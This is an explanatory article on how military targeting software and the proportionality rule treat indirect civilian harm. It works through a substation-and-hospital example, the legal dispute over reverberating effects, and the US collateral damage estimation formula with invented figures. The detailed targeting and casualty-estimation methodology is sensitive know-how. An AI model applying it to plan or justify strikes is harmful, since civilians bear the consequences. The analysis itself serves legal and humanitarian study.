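# How military AI targeting and proportionality assessment treat indirect civilian harm and political effects

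## Targeting decisions and where software enters them

Military targeting is the process of selecting and ranking targets and matching a weapon or other means to each. Most of the work happens away from the battlefield. Staff officers study how an adversary's forces and supplies depend on one another, keep lists of candidate targets, estimate what a given weapon would do to them and to nearby civilians, and assess the strike's effects afterwards. Software has long helped with this work, and in recent wars, systems that use machine learning have reportedly begun to propose targets too.

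The targeting process considers civilian harm mainly as the deaths, injuries and property damage that the weapon itself may cause. A strike can also hurt people far from it, for instance by cutting the power to a hospital, and it can change how a population or an allied government behaves towards the attacker. Lawyers disagree about how far an attacker must consider these effects, which are also harder to predict than blast damage. Software that ranks targets can take account of them only if someone has put them into it.

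### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that gives people information, rankings or recommendations for a decision they formally make themselves. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that such software may describe (flag the relevant items in a mass of intelligence), predict (where enemy troops will move) or recommend (nominate a target or propose a course of action). A system may do one or more of these, and it need not use machine learning, since older systems run on hand-written rules.

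Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The same weapon can also have a mode that requires a human decision. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own.

The word "formally" matters in the definition because the human's decision may be limited in practice. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats the final human decision as part of what defines a decision-support system. But Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 that these tools now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this may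 leave the person at the end with little to decide. An officer who picks from a ranked list makes a decision, but only among the options on the list. Legal responsibility stays with people in any case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has told the United Nations that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

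### The rules on proportionality and precautions

Two rules of the law of armed conflict, both in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, are relevant to everything that follows. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its joint targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), contains the proportionality rule in nearly the same words.

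The proportionality rule bans an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the treaty wording that Dorsey quotes in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025). Harm is incidental when the attacker is aiming at something else; aiming at civilians is unlawful whatever the gain. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what could be expected beforehand, so a strike that ought to have looked excessive is unlawful even if the building turns out to be empty. A strike may be lawful if it kills people whose presence nobody could have foreseen. The rule does not set how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. A commander has to judge that, and Dorsey worries that decision-support systems will reduce the judgement to a computation.

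The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible with the time and information they have.

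Wolf shows that verification starts well before an operator looks at a screen. First, someone decides which class of people or objects counts as a lawful target. Someone then chooses a method for sorting candidates into that class and the features to sort them by. The sorting comes next, and then the target is located. If the chosen features pick out the wrong objects, even an attentive operator may never notice. Wolf therefore holds that the duty to verify applies at every stage, including those where engineers and lawyers make the choices.

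### A substation with two users

Suppose an armed force wants to disable an enemy headquarters in a town. The headquarters and the town's hospital both draw power from the same electrical substation, which lowers the voltage of incoming electricity for local use. The substation is a dual-use object, meaning that it serves both military and civilian purposes.

Direct harm is death, injury or damage that the weapon itself causes through blast, fragments, heat or collapsing structures. The explosion might kill a technician on duty, or a wall might fall on the family next door. Indirect harm, which some writers call reverberating effects, is civilian harm that follows from the direct damage. If a strike cuts power to a hospital, its generator may run out of fuel, and patients on ventilators may die two days later, far from the strike. Political effects are changes in attitudes, cooperation, recruitment,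 violence or relations between states that follow from an attack. Townspeople might stop passing information to the attacking side, or an allied government might withdraw the use of an airfield.

US doctrine separates direct from indirect effects differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define direct effects as the immediate, first-order consequences of an action, and indirect effects as delayed or displaced consequences that arise through intermediate events. They class all collateral damage as a second-order effect. The technician's death is therefore a second-order effect in the manual, even though the weapon killed him directly.

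On the manual's definition, the military gain from this strike is itself an indirect effect. The attacker wants to cut power to the headquarters, and destroying the transformers cuts power to the hospital in the same way. An analyst who traces the power supply to the headquarters has therefore done part of the work of identifying the harm to patients. Whether anyone also traces it to the hospital depends on what the staff set out to look for.

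### The substation in the targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases, which may overlap and repeat. Other countries divide the cycle somewhat differently. US officers still learn the phases by the names in the 2018 manual (Joint Targeting School, *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus*, 2026).

The cycle begins with the commander's aim, which here might be to keep the headquarters from directing its units for three days. The commander sets priorities and restrictions, and the staff propose signs of success to look for later, such as a fall in radio traffic. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for this step is still more an aspiration than a practice, though computer wargames may influence the aims indirectly. The choice of signs matters later because a staff that plans to monitor radio traffic may have no plan to monitor the hospital.

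In the next step, target development, analysts treat the adversary as a set of linked systems, including electric power, and ask what the headquarters depends on. Software has many uses at this stage. It can detect antennas or vehicles in satellite images, combine the images with intercepted signals and written reports, and rank the resulting candidates. Blanchard and Bruun describe reported uses in which a system marks a person as a possible target because data on their habits resemble data on people already under suspicion.

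People decide whether a candidate becomes a target. A board or similar body validates it by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the commander sees a high risk of dual use, intelligence agencies can also vet the target, examining what it does and how uncertain the evidence is. Vetting could reveal that the hospital depends on the substation, but it is optional and its result does not bind the commander. The hospital belongs on the no-strike list, the register of protected sites, but the substation that feeds it need not be listed.

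The manual's checklist for analysing a target is meant to measure how much the target matters to the adversary and how easily an attacker can disrupt it, but an analyst could also use it to estimate indirect harm. It includes reserves (the stored supplies available once normal supply stops), recuperation (the time and cost of restoring the function) and depth (the time before a disruption shows in the system's output). These quantities indicate when the headquarters would lose power and for how long. They would also be a large part of any estimate of indirect harm at the hospital, where they are the hours of generator fuel and the days of repair work.

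In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners choose the means. They look for the part of the substation whose loss would stop it working, match weapons to that part, discard infeasible options and estimate the effects of the rest. Established computer models predict how likely a munition is to wreck a structure, based on the structure's size and hardness and the munition's angle of fall. Blanchard and Bruun also mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law. Software can also support collateral damage estimation, which predicts before a strike which civilians and civilian objects its weapons may harm. This procedure produces a casualty estimate, the number of civilian casualties expected from that one strike.

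Under US doctrine, planners in this phase should identify the first-, second- and higher-order effects of every feasible option. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's examples of higher-order effects are the diplomatic and public-relations consequences of collateral damage and the cost of restoring damaged infrastructure after the fighting. The doctrine therefore covers at least some indirect and political effects, but it gives planners less help with these than with casualties. The manual refers them to a separate instruction with a repeatable procedure for estimating casualties, while for higher-order effects it gives the examples.

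A commander then approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list of targets. Each target's file should contain the findings of target development, the weapons that would work, the collateral damage estimate and a calculation of whether the weapon would get through the enemy's defences. Indirect harm has no entry of its own, but it can reach the commander if somebody includes it in another entry or raises it at the meeting. Software may lay out options and show which weapons are available, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that a decision with civilian lives at stake will not come "solely" from a mechanistic or numeric process. If the expected collateral damage exceeds set criteria, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

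During the strike phase the unit plans its mission in detail and checks that the target is where it should be and still worth attacking. Software can track a moving target or alert an operator when it reaches a certain place. A person gives the order to engage. The substation will not move, so the staff can prepare for weeks. The same legal standards apply to a target that appears without warning, but the manual accepts that the staff may know less about it. When they have only minutes to decide, they can easily overlook who else depends on the target.

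Assessment is the sixth and last phase of the cycle. Analysts estimate the damage to the target (the battle damage assessment), review how the munition performed, assess collateral damage and recommend whether to strike again. Software can help detect damage and draft the reports, but a commander decides on a second strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff place higher-order effects after an engagement, apart from collateral damage, "outside the scope of phase 6". This matters for the hospital because phase 6 does not require anyone to check the effects that planners had to estimate in phase 3. A wider assessment of the campaign may detect those effects, but will not necessarily trace them to this strike.

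### How a missing quantity loses its influence

Suppose now that a program ranks two ways of silencing the headquarters. Its objective function, the formula whose value an algorithm tries to make as high or as low as possible, might be

S = V − 2C

where V is the military value of the option and C the casualty estimate. (The formula and all the numbers are invented for the illustration.) Bombing the transformers has V = 8 and C = 1, which gives a score of 6. Cutting only the branch line to the headquarters is easier for the enemy to repair, so V = 7; with C = 1 the score is 5. The program recommends the transformers.

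Let H be the number of patients who would die because the hospital loses power. H is 4 if the transformers are hit and 0 if only the branch line is. The formula leaves out H, so the scores are 6 and 5 whatever the value of H. If the formula counted these deaths like the others, S = V − 2(C + H), the transformers would score −2 and the branch line would still score 5. The order reverses once H for the transformers exceeds one half, so an omission like this can change which target the program ranks first.

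Adding H to the formula does not help if the data do not show which buildings the substation supplies. The program then cannot distinguish this substation from one that supplies only the headquarters, so whoever set up the program must leave H at zero or guess. Another variable, such as the distance to the nearest hospital, may partly substitute for the missing data, but only if the designers give it a weight or the program learns one from past cases.

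Post-strike reports supply the past cases from which a model can learn. Suppose developers train a model to forecast deaths and score it by the square of its error. The report on an earlier, similar strike records one death, from the blast, but four patients died later and no one connected their deaths with the attack. A correct forecast of five deaths would receive a penalty of (5 − 1)² = 16, while a forecast of one would receive none. Training on such records pushes the model towards forecasting too few deaths, and more records of the same kind strengthen this effect.

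A person can still supply what the program lacks. A commander who knows about the hospital can refuse the strike or restrict the target so that pilots may attack only the branch line, but that knowledge has to come from a source other than the score. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own critical judgement. The usual remedy is to have the operator look for mistakes, but here the operator may find none. The substation does power the headquarters, the weapon would destroy it, and the casualty estimate of one may be correct for the blast.

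## Which indirect effects the law requires an attacker to count

Whether an attacker has to count the patients in the hospital depends on the words "expected", "incidental", "excessive", and "concrete and direct" in the proportionality rule, Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol.

The proportionality rule uses the word "direct" only for the military advantage, so Gillard (2018) argues in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that civilian harm counts however many steps separate it from the explosion. In her example, an attack damages a power station, water purification stops, and civilians fall ill and die. Her paper draws on consultations with military and government lawyers, humanitarian organisations and academics, though she does not claim to speak for all of them.

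### What an attacker can expect

Gillard derives two tests from the phrase "expected to cause". Under the test of causation, harm counts if it would not occur but for the attack. The one exception is harm that another party's conduct produces and that does not arise from the attack's physical effects. If the enemy executes people in retaliation for a strike, the attacker need not count those deaths. Gillard does count people whom the enemy has forced to act as human shields, because the attacker's weapon kills them. She also counts harm that sanctions make worse. If sanctions stop a country from importing spare parts for a damaged water plant, the resulting disease still comes from the physical damage. A long wait for a foreign-made transformer would likewise add to the harm from a strike on a substation.

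An indirect effect is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the attacker's place should have foreseen it with the information that person had or ought to have had. This depends on time and resources, so a staff with weeks to study a substation has less excuse for overlooking a hospital that the substation supplies than a patrol under fire would have. Several states, including the United Kingdom and Australia, declared on ratifying the protocol that commanders have to base their decisions on the information "reasonably available" to them at the time. Gillard treats this as a minimum, so an attacker who knows more must use that knowledge.

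Foreseeability is separate from likelihood. In Gillard's view, the word "expected" implies no particular degree of certainty, so an unlikely harm still counts but carries less weight. If planners see a one-in-four chance that the hospital's generator will fail, they must still count the patient deaths that could result, but they can give them less weight than deaths they regard as nearly certain.

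An attacker might also plan to capture the town and restore its power within days. Gillard accepts that foreseeable repairs can reduce the expected harm, but thinks fighting is too unpredictable for such plans to carry much weight. Laurent Gisel reports that many experts at a 2016 meeting of the ICRC and Université Laval also found such plans too speculative. Gillard gives no meaningful weight to relief from aid agencies, and finds it perverse to justify more harm by expecting them to deal with it.

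It is harder to establish how widely states share this approach. In a 2016 article on explosive weapons in populated areas, Robinson and Nohle found that states and commentators increasingly accept a duty to consider reverberating effects, but found no consensus on its scope. The ICRC's *War in cities* (2017) uses the term "reverberating effects" without limiting the kind of harm, whereas the treaty lists only deaths, injuries and damage to objects.

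### Narrower readings

Some lawyers would count fewer indirect effects. A manual on the law of air and missile warfare records that its experts could not agree whether reverberating effects belong in the assessment, and that some thought harm could be too "remote" to include. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* excludes remote harms but includes deaths at a hospital that loses its electricity, provided the attacker expects them very soon after striking the power plant. Targeting law writers Ian Henderson and Kate Reece also favour a narrower reading than Gillard's.

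Gillard rejects remoteness as a test because its supporters do not explain what the word means or where the limit would lie. The American hospital example helps only a little, since "very soon" could mean an hour or a week. Planners can usually predict the next few days better than the next year, which gives a cut-off some practical appeal, but Gillard's approach already accounts for this by giving less weight to uncertain harm. The two approaches differ most where harm is late but likely. If a staff has good evidence that an epidemic will follow in three months, Gillard would require the staff to count it, while a cut-off based on time would exclude it however good the evidence was. The treaty's wording supports Gillard here, since its drafters restricted the advantage with the word "direct" but did not restrict the harm in this way.

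### The substation under both readings

The substation is a lawful target because it powers the headquarters, so the wrecked transformers do not count as damage to a civilian object. Gillard uses the similar example of a power station that supplies a military compound and a hospital, and reports general agreement that planners must count foreseeable deaths and injuries from the loss of a dual-use object's civilian function. Patients who die within hours therefore count on either reading. If the generator keeps them alive for two days, their deaths probably still come soon enough to count under the American manual.

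Suppose the town's water pumps also lose power, families drink from the river, and cholera appears two months later. Gillard would count the illness if each step was reasonably foreseeable. She treats disease as a form of injury, partly because it would be absurd to count the blast injuries from a nuclear weapon but ignore the radiation sickness. The delay and the number of steps may make the outbreak less likely and so reduce its weight. Under the American manual, the same outbreak looks too remote to count. The choice between these readings could decide whether the attack is proportionate, because an epidemic may kill many more people than the explosion.

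When a school closes for a term because it has no electricity, nobody has been injured and no civilian object has been damaged, so Gillard's criteria exclude the lost lessons. If soldiers use a one-room school as a communications centre, it becomes a lawful target, but some experts would still give some weight to the teaching that its destruction ends. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* treats the prolonged disruption of education as a harm that proportionality assessments are likely to underestimate. That view is hard to defend as a reading of the proportionality rule, given the treaty's list of harms. The disruption fits better under the separate duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which Gillard reads as covering the loss of civilian functions where an attacker can feasibly avoid it.

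### Losses and political effects outside the rule

The proportionality rule covers only death, injury and damage to objects. It therefore excludes lost income and inconveniences such as queuing for water or going without light. It also excludes displacement, but in Gillard's view displacement can influence the assessment indirectly. Destroying an occupied home should weigh more than destroying an empty one, in part because the residents will have to leave.

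Whether an attacker must count mental harm is less settled. Gillard sees no reason in principle to exclude it, but most of the state practice she examined does not take it into account. NATO's targeting doctrine mentions psychological effects but states that there is no agreed method for estimating them. Even if armed forces began to count psychological illness, anger at the attacker would not qualify, because it is not an injury.

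The rule also mostly excludes harm later caused by people angered by the attack. If townspeople join an armed group after the strike and that group kills civilians elsewhere, the deaths result from another party's conduct, not from the physical effects of the attack. They fall under Gillard's exception, as the retaliatory executions do. Most political effects therefore do not count as incidental harm, even when they are foreseeable.

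Political gains do not count as military advantage either, and Gillard also excludes economic benefits and the weakening of civilian morale. An attacker may not justify the blackout by hoping that it will turn the town against its government. Planners must be able to identify and quantify the advantage, and it must flow directly from the attack. In practice, political aims can be hard to exclude. In a 2014 report on North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court decided not to open an investigation. Gillard recounts that the prosecutor took the presumed military advantage to include a demonstration of military power, which is at least partly a political aim.

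Resentment could still affect the assessment of military advantage. If the attacker loses its local informants because of the strike, the strike may bring less advantage than planners hoped, which would be a reason to lower the value of the target. Only reactions with military consequences would count in this way, and the townspeople's anger itself would still not count as civilian harm.

States also have some room to choose how much activity they assess together. Many have declared that they will judge the advantage from "the attack considered as a whole". If silencing the headquarters matters mainly because it helps an offensive elsewhere, planners may count the advantage of the whole operation, but Gillard insists that they must then count the harm from the whole operation too. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, quotes a 2024 ICRC warning about interpretations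 that define military advantage "with increasing generosity" while leaving long-term reverberating effects out of the harm.

### When the harm is excessive

Neither the protocol nor military manuals explain how much harm is excessive. Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance between civilian harm and military advantage has to be large. The Statute of the International Criminal Court uses the stricter phrase "clearly excessive", but it does so to define a war crime and doesn't change the underlying rule. The manuals give extreme examples, such as bombing a single fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city (excessive) or an ammunition depot with one farmer ploughing beside it (not excessive). Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and later sections cover experiments on how officers make them.

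Court practice offers little more guidance. In 2010 the German federal prosecutor decided not to prosecute anyone over a NATO air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen in Afghanistan. The prosecutor concluded that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to keeping the fuel from the insurgents and disrupting their regional command. The decision does not establish how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify in other strikes.

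The state of a town before an attack matters a great deal when assessing indirect harm. Gillard would give more weight to damage at a water plant if earlier attacks had already damaged others. But she finds little support for adding up the harm from separate attacks, an approach a chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal once suggested. An attacker that disables a grid one substation at a time therefore need not add up the harm from the strikes unless they form a single operation. But the harm from each further strike should count for more, because civilians have less supply left.

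The duty to take precautions applies even when the harm is not excessive. If cutting the branch line would silence the headquarters about as well, the planners may have to choose it without reaching the question of proportionality. The duty covers the same kinds of incidental harm as the proportionality rule, so planners who leave the hospital out of the proportionality assessment are likely to overlook it when considering precautions too.

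### The dispute over "incidental" harm

Lawyers agree that incidental harm occurs in the course of an attack on a military target, but they disagree about whether it also has a maximum size. Daniele (2024), in *Incidentality of the civilian harm in international humanitarian law*, argued that proportionality applies only if the harm is truly incidental. As Sari summarises the argument, the harm must be a lesser effect of the attack and must not be almost certain, and the attack must not directly hit more civilians than lawful targets. Daniele's main example is bombing a tower block full of civilians to reach an enemy unit in the basement. He considers such an attack indiscriminate from the start, so the attacker cannot justify it by weighing the residents' lives against the value of the unit.

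Sari replied that civilians can suffer incidental harm at the same instant as the target and from the same blast. If a helicopter fires on a military vehicle with a civilian passenger, lawyers already treat the passenger's death as a matter of proportionality. He argues that a rule that counted only secondary harm as incidental would forbid most uses of explosive weapons near civilians.

Daniele and Sari have both since made concessions. In *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part I*, Daniele (2026) objected to Sari's description of incidental harm as "fortuitous", since planners calculate it in advance. In *What We Are Really Arguing About*, Sari (2026) conceded the point about the word but not the rest of the argument. In part II of his rejoinder (2026), Daniele denied wanting a strict numerical limit. He also accepted that the treaty's ban on treating several targets in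 a town as one area does not compare numbers of civilians with numbers of targets, though his earlier argument had implied that it does.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to read the International Criminal Court's judgment in the *Katanga* case, which concerned an attack on a Congolese village in 2003. The judges held that civilian damage may be so great that the attacker appears to have meant to hit civilians. Daniele infers that incidental harm must have some upper limit relative to the lawful targets. He adds that under the court's case law an attacker who is virtually certain of a result can intend it without desiring it. Sari treats the scale of the harm as evidence of what the attacker was aiming at, to be weighed with other evidence such as whether the attacker took precautions. In his view, virtual certainty bears on the attacker's guilt once a court has established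 the object of the attack, but does not itself establish that object. The *Katanga* passage fits Sari's reading more easily, because it describes an inference that judges may draw and sets no threshold. The two would rarely disagree about the result in extreme cases, since Sari also thinks that levelling a full tower to kill a handful of fighters would almost certainly be unlawful.

Deaths at the hospital raise less difficulty because they are indirect. The Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* calls homes damaged by secondary explosions at an ammunition depot "perhaps the paradigmatic example" of incidental harm. Numbers could still matter if planners were virtually certain that the blackout would kill hundreds of patients and the headquarters held ten officers. Sari would have a commander weigh those deaths, while Daniele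 would ask whether the officers had become a "fig leaf" for an attack on civilians, in which case no weighing is allowed. A formula such as V − 2C cannot express that limit, because a high enough military value always outweighs the deaths.

### The 2022 Political Declaration

States have also addressed indirect harm in the Political Declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which was adopted in Dublin in November 2022 and is not legally binding. More than 80 states, including the United States, have endorsed it. They commit their armed forces to take into account the direct and indirect effects on civilians that they can reasonably foresee, when planning operations and when carrying out attacks in populated areas. They also undertake to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons there, "as appropriate", when they expect civilian harm, and to assess the damage afterwards as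 far as feasible.

Unlike the proportionality rule, the declaration expressly mentions indirect effects, and its test is foreseeability rather than remoteness. But a state can endorse it as good policy and still deny that the law requires as much. The United States has done roughly this, since its manual still excludes remote harms. The commitment's practical effect will depend on whether armed forces write indirect effects into their planning procedures.

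### Whether better prediction widens the duty

An attacker with a model of the electricity grid could foresee more of a strike's effects than an attacker with only a street map. Geairon gives the example of a substation that serves both military users and a city. A planner without a model knows only that a blackout might affect hospitals and water pumps, while a planner with one may have estimates of how long the blackout will last and which districts will lose water. Geairon concludes that such software creates no new legal obligations but raises the level of diligence expected under the existing ones. She acknowledges that there is little public documentation of how militaries use these tools, and she argues partly by analogy with civilian infrastructure models.

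Gillard's account of foreseeability supports much of this conclusion. An attacker must use the information it has, so a staff that has run the model cannot later claim that it did not foresee the hospital's blackout. What an attacker ought to know also depends on its capabilities, so a force that could easily run such a model may have to do so when it has weeks to plan. Otherwise it could protect itself legally by choosing not to run the model. A poorly equipped force attacking the same substation may have a lighter duty, even though the patients are in the same danger.

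A prediction can also make a planner too confident. Geairon points out that data from war zones often miss improvised repairs, alternative networks and informal aid routes. A model built on such data may show little harm because it has little information about the people at risk. That would not make the harm legally unforeseeable. If a reasonable officer would have known that the hospital had no working generator, the officer has to count the patients, even if the model is based on the assumption that the hospital has one.

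Better prediction would have less effect under the American manual. A reliable forecast could bring the cholera outbreak into the assessment if "remote" means uncertain, but not if it means distant in time. On either reading, the attacker has to count only the kinds of harm that the treaty lists. Even if a model correctly forecast how many townspeople would join an armed group after the strike, the proportionality rule would not require the attacker to count them as civilian harm.

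## How expected civilian casualties are calculated before a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes in detail how US forces estimate civilian casualties. The United States has released the document, which was originally for military and government use only. A newer edition, CJCSI 3160.01D, dates from 2021, so some details may have changed.

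An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), merged a 2007 manual for estimating casualties with a 2007 policy on protected sites. It also authorised two computer programs for making the estimates. However, an analyst can apply the method without software by measuring distances on an image, looking up a radius in a table and filling in a worksheet.

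The Joint Chiefs of Staff build the 2015 method around five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects, toxic hazards or serious environmental concerns within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or way of attacking reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
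5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

The analyst who makes the estimate has to confirm that someone else has identified the target. If that person has mistaken a family home for a headquarters, the estimate will include the neighbours but not the family. The calculation can settle the administrative part of the fifth question, but the commander still has to make the legal judgement.

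### The no-strike list

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of sites in its area that the law of war or US policy protects, and planners must check every target against the latest version before a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps, as well as dams and plants whose destruction could flood an area or release toxic substances. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, food stores and most public utilities.

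Electrical substations and water pumping stations are both in Category II. Every command must start its list with a core set of facility types, which covers all water supply facilities, including pumping stations, but not electrical substations. A command may add substations, but a list built from the core set alone would include a town's pumping stations and omit the substation that powers them.

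A site can lose its protection. If the enemy stores weapons in a school, for example, the regional commander or a delegate may take the school off the list and approve an attack. Units may attack without waiting for approval if intelligence confirms the military use and time is short, or if they are under fire from the building. For a dual-use object, analysts record the military use in the database, and the command may then strike it.

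The list may be incomplete, particularly in small places. By default, intelligence agencies work on the national capital first and towns of fewer than 20,000 people last. Analysts therefore also have to search images for protected sites missing from the list. The images should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. Many people can move into a building in that time without changing how it looks from above.

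### The hazard radius

To find out who is at risk, the analyst draws a circle around the point where the weapon should strike, or a band around the outline of a larger target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the radius of the circle, or the width of the band, the collateral effects radius. It combines the reach of the weapon's dangerous effects with an allowance for error, and a technical group publishes the values in tables.

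The allowance for error has two parts. The first, CE90, is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 per cent of munitions should land. The second, TLE90, allows for mistakes in the target's coordinates, and is the distance within which the true location lies 90 per cent of the time. The total error is

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If CE90 is 6 metres and TLE90 is 8 metres (invented values), the total error is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres.

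People outside the circle can still be seriously wounded. In the first three levels of analysis, the radius is the distance at which someone standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a wound that needs treatment at a medical facility. The fourth level instead uses a less than 1 per cent chance of structural damage to a nearby building from the blast. The radii include some safety margin. They are rounded up, and for guided weapons they are based on the least accurate guidance system that each warhead can carry.

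When the target is a moving vehicle, the analyst can instead draw the zones around the buildings along its route. The crew then tries to hit the vehicle on a stretch of road outside all the zones.

### Five levels of analysis

The analyst starts with the largest circle and shrinks it by restricting how the unit may attack. If the circle contains no protected people or objects, the result is usually "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the result is "high" and the analyst continues to a further level.

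| Level | What the analyst uses | Limits on the attack if the result is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius for almost all conventional weapons | Any conventional weapon, with a few exceptions |
| 2 | The largest radii for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | The radius for a particular weapon and fuze | That weapon and fuze |
| 4 | The radius for blast damage to the type of building nearby | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target |
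| 5 | An estimate of the number of casualties | The weapon analysed, and sometimes a time of day |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that each further restriction can make the mission riskier or less likely to succeed. A bomb that explodes underground throws out fewer fragments, but it may also do less damage to the target. Some precautions protect one group of civilians but put another at greater risk. A shell that bursts in the air is less likely to bring down a building, but its fragments are more dangerous to people outdoors.

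At level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are inside buildings, which give them some protection from fragments. If intelligence indicates that people will be outside, for example at a football match, the analyst must count them at level 5.

A dual-use target such as the substation always requires a level 5 casualty estimate, even if the circle around it is otherwise empty. Targets with involuntary human shields also require one, as do strikes that would unavoidably release a toxic hazard.

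Trained analysts make formal estimates and must requalify if they go a year without making one. When time is short, a forward observer, an air controller on the ground or the aircrew can make a quicker estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a "degraded mode" that can increase risk.

### The casualty formula

At level 5, the analyst makes a separate calculation for each building or outdoor area that the weapon may affect:

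casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

A building's affected area is its length times its width times its number of floors times the fraction of the building inside the circle. Analysts estimate that fraction by eye, to the nearest 5 per cent.

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. Each regional command has tables of these figures for different kinds of buildings, with separate values for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the data. Analysts can replace the standard figure with a better one if, for instance, someone has watched the building and knows how many people sleep there.

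The casualty factor, either 1.0 or 0.25, is the fraction of people in the affected area whom the attack is likely to kill or injure. The factor is 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in the affected part of a dual-use target. For people in other buildings, it is 1.0 if any part of the building is within half the radius and 0.25 otherwise. The estimate counts deaths and injuries together, so an estimate of five casualties may include people who are injured but not killed.

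Suppose a block of flats near a target measures 60 by 40 feet and has three floors, so its floor area is 7,200 square feet. (All figures in this example are invented.) Half the building is inside the circle, so the affected area is 3,600 square feet. None of that area is within half the radius, so the factor is 0.25. The population density is 5 at night and 2 during the day.

Night: 3.6 × 5 × 0.25 = 4.5, rounded up to 5

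Day: 3.6 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.8, rounded up to 2

If the casualty threshold is 3, only the night estimate exceeds it. The analyst reports "CDE 5 Low" (CDE stands for collateral damage estimation) and adds the restriction "Day attack only".

The estimate depends heavily on which side of a cutoff the building falls. If planners move the aimpoint a few feet closer, one corner of the block may come within half the radius. With half the building still affected, the factor rises to 1.0, and the estimates become 18 at night and 8 during the day. Both now exceed the threshold, although the danger to residents has hardly changed. A simple rule is useful to an officer working by hand, but a program that searched for the aimpoint with the lowest estimate would tend to choose points just on the favourable side of the cutoff.

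The estimate is also accurate only if the population figure is. If relatives fleeing fighting elsewhere have doubled the number of people in the flats, the night-time estimate should be 9, but it will still be 5 if nobody has noticed them.

Now suppose the target is the substation, with the same block of flats beside it. The substation is a dual-use object, so it goes on the first line of the worksheet. Intelligence shows that one technician is there at all times, so the analyst enters 1. The total is 5.5 at night and 2.8 during the day, which the analyst rounds up to 6 and 3. A daytime attack is still within the threshold, because an estimate equal to it counts as low.

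The hospital is a mile away, outside the circle, so it adds nothing to either total. The density tables include a figure for hospitals, but the analyst would use it only if the weapon's effects might reach the building. Attacking by day reduces the danger to people in the flats, but the hospital still loses power.

### The casualty threshold

The secretary of defense or the president sets the casualty threshold in the rules of engagement for an operation. If neither does, the regional commander may set one. When every available estimate is above the threshold, the target counts as "sensitive" and the decision goes to the secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it. Targets whose political consequences might be serious also count as sensitive.

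The threshold determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. If the threshold is 10, an attack expected to cause 9 casualties for a trivial military gain falls below it but would still be disproportionate. If the threshold is 0, an estimate of 0.1 is rounded up to 1 and the decision must be made in Washington, even if the attack would clearly be proportionate. The threshold applies to each target separately, so ten strikes with an estimate of 3 each would all stay within a threshold of 3, although together they would be expected to cause 30 casualties.

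The Joint Chiefs of Staff say nobody should present the estimate as a precise "casualty count". They require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the measures used to reduce harm. But the worksheet has space for only one number per period, not a range, so an estimate of 5 from a week of observation looks the same as one from a standard table.

### Harm that the calculation excludes

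The Joint Chiefs of Staff list several things the method leaves out. It assumes that weapons work as designed, so it does not account for malfunctions or unknown delivery errors. It does not count pedestrians, passing drivers and others whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. It also leaves out secondary explosions, in which a strike sets off munitions or fuel at the target, because nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage they do.

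The tables assume soft soil and rolling terrain, but the hazard can reach much farther on flat, open ground. The method doesn't require an estimate for some weapons, such as tank guns and smaller aircraft cannon, though the law of war still applies to them.

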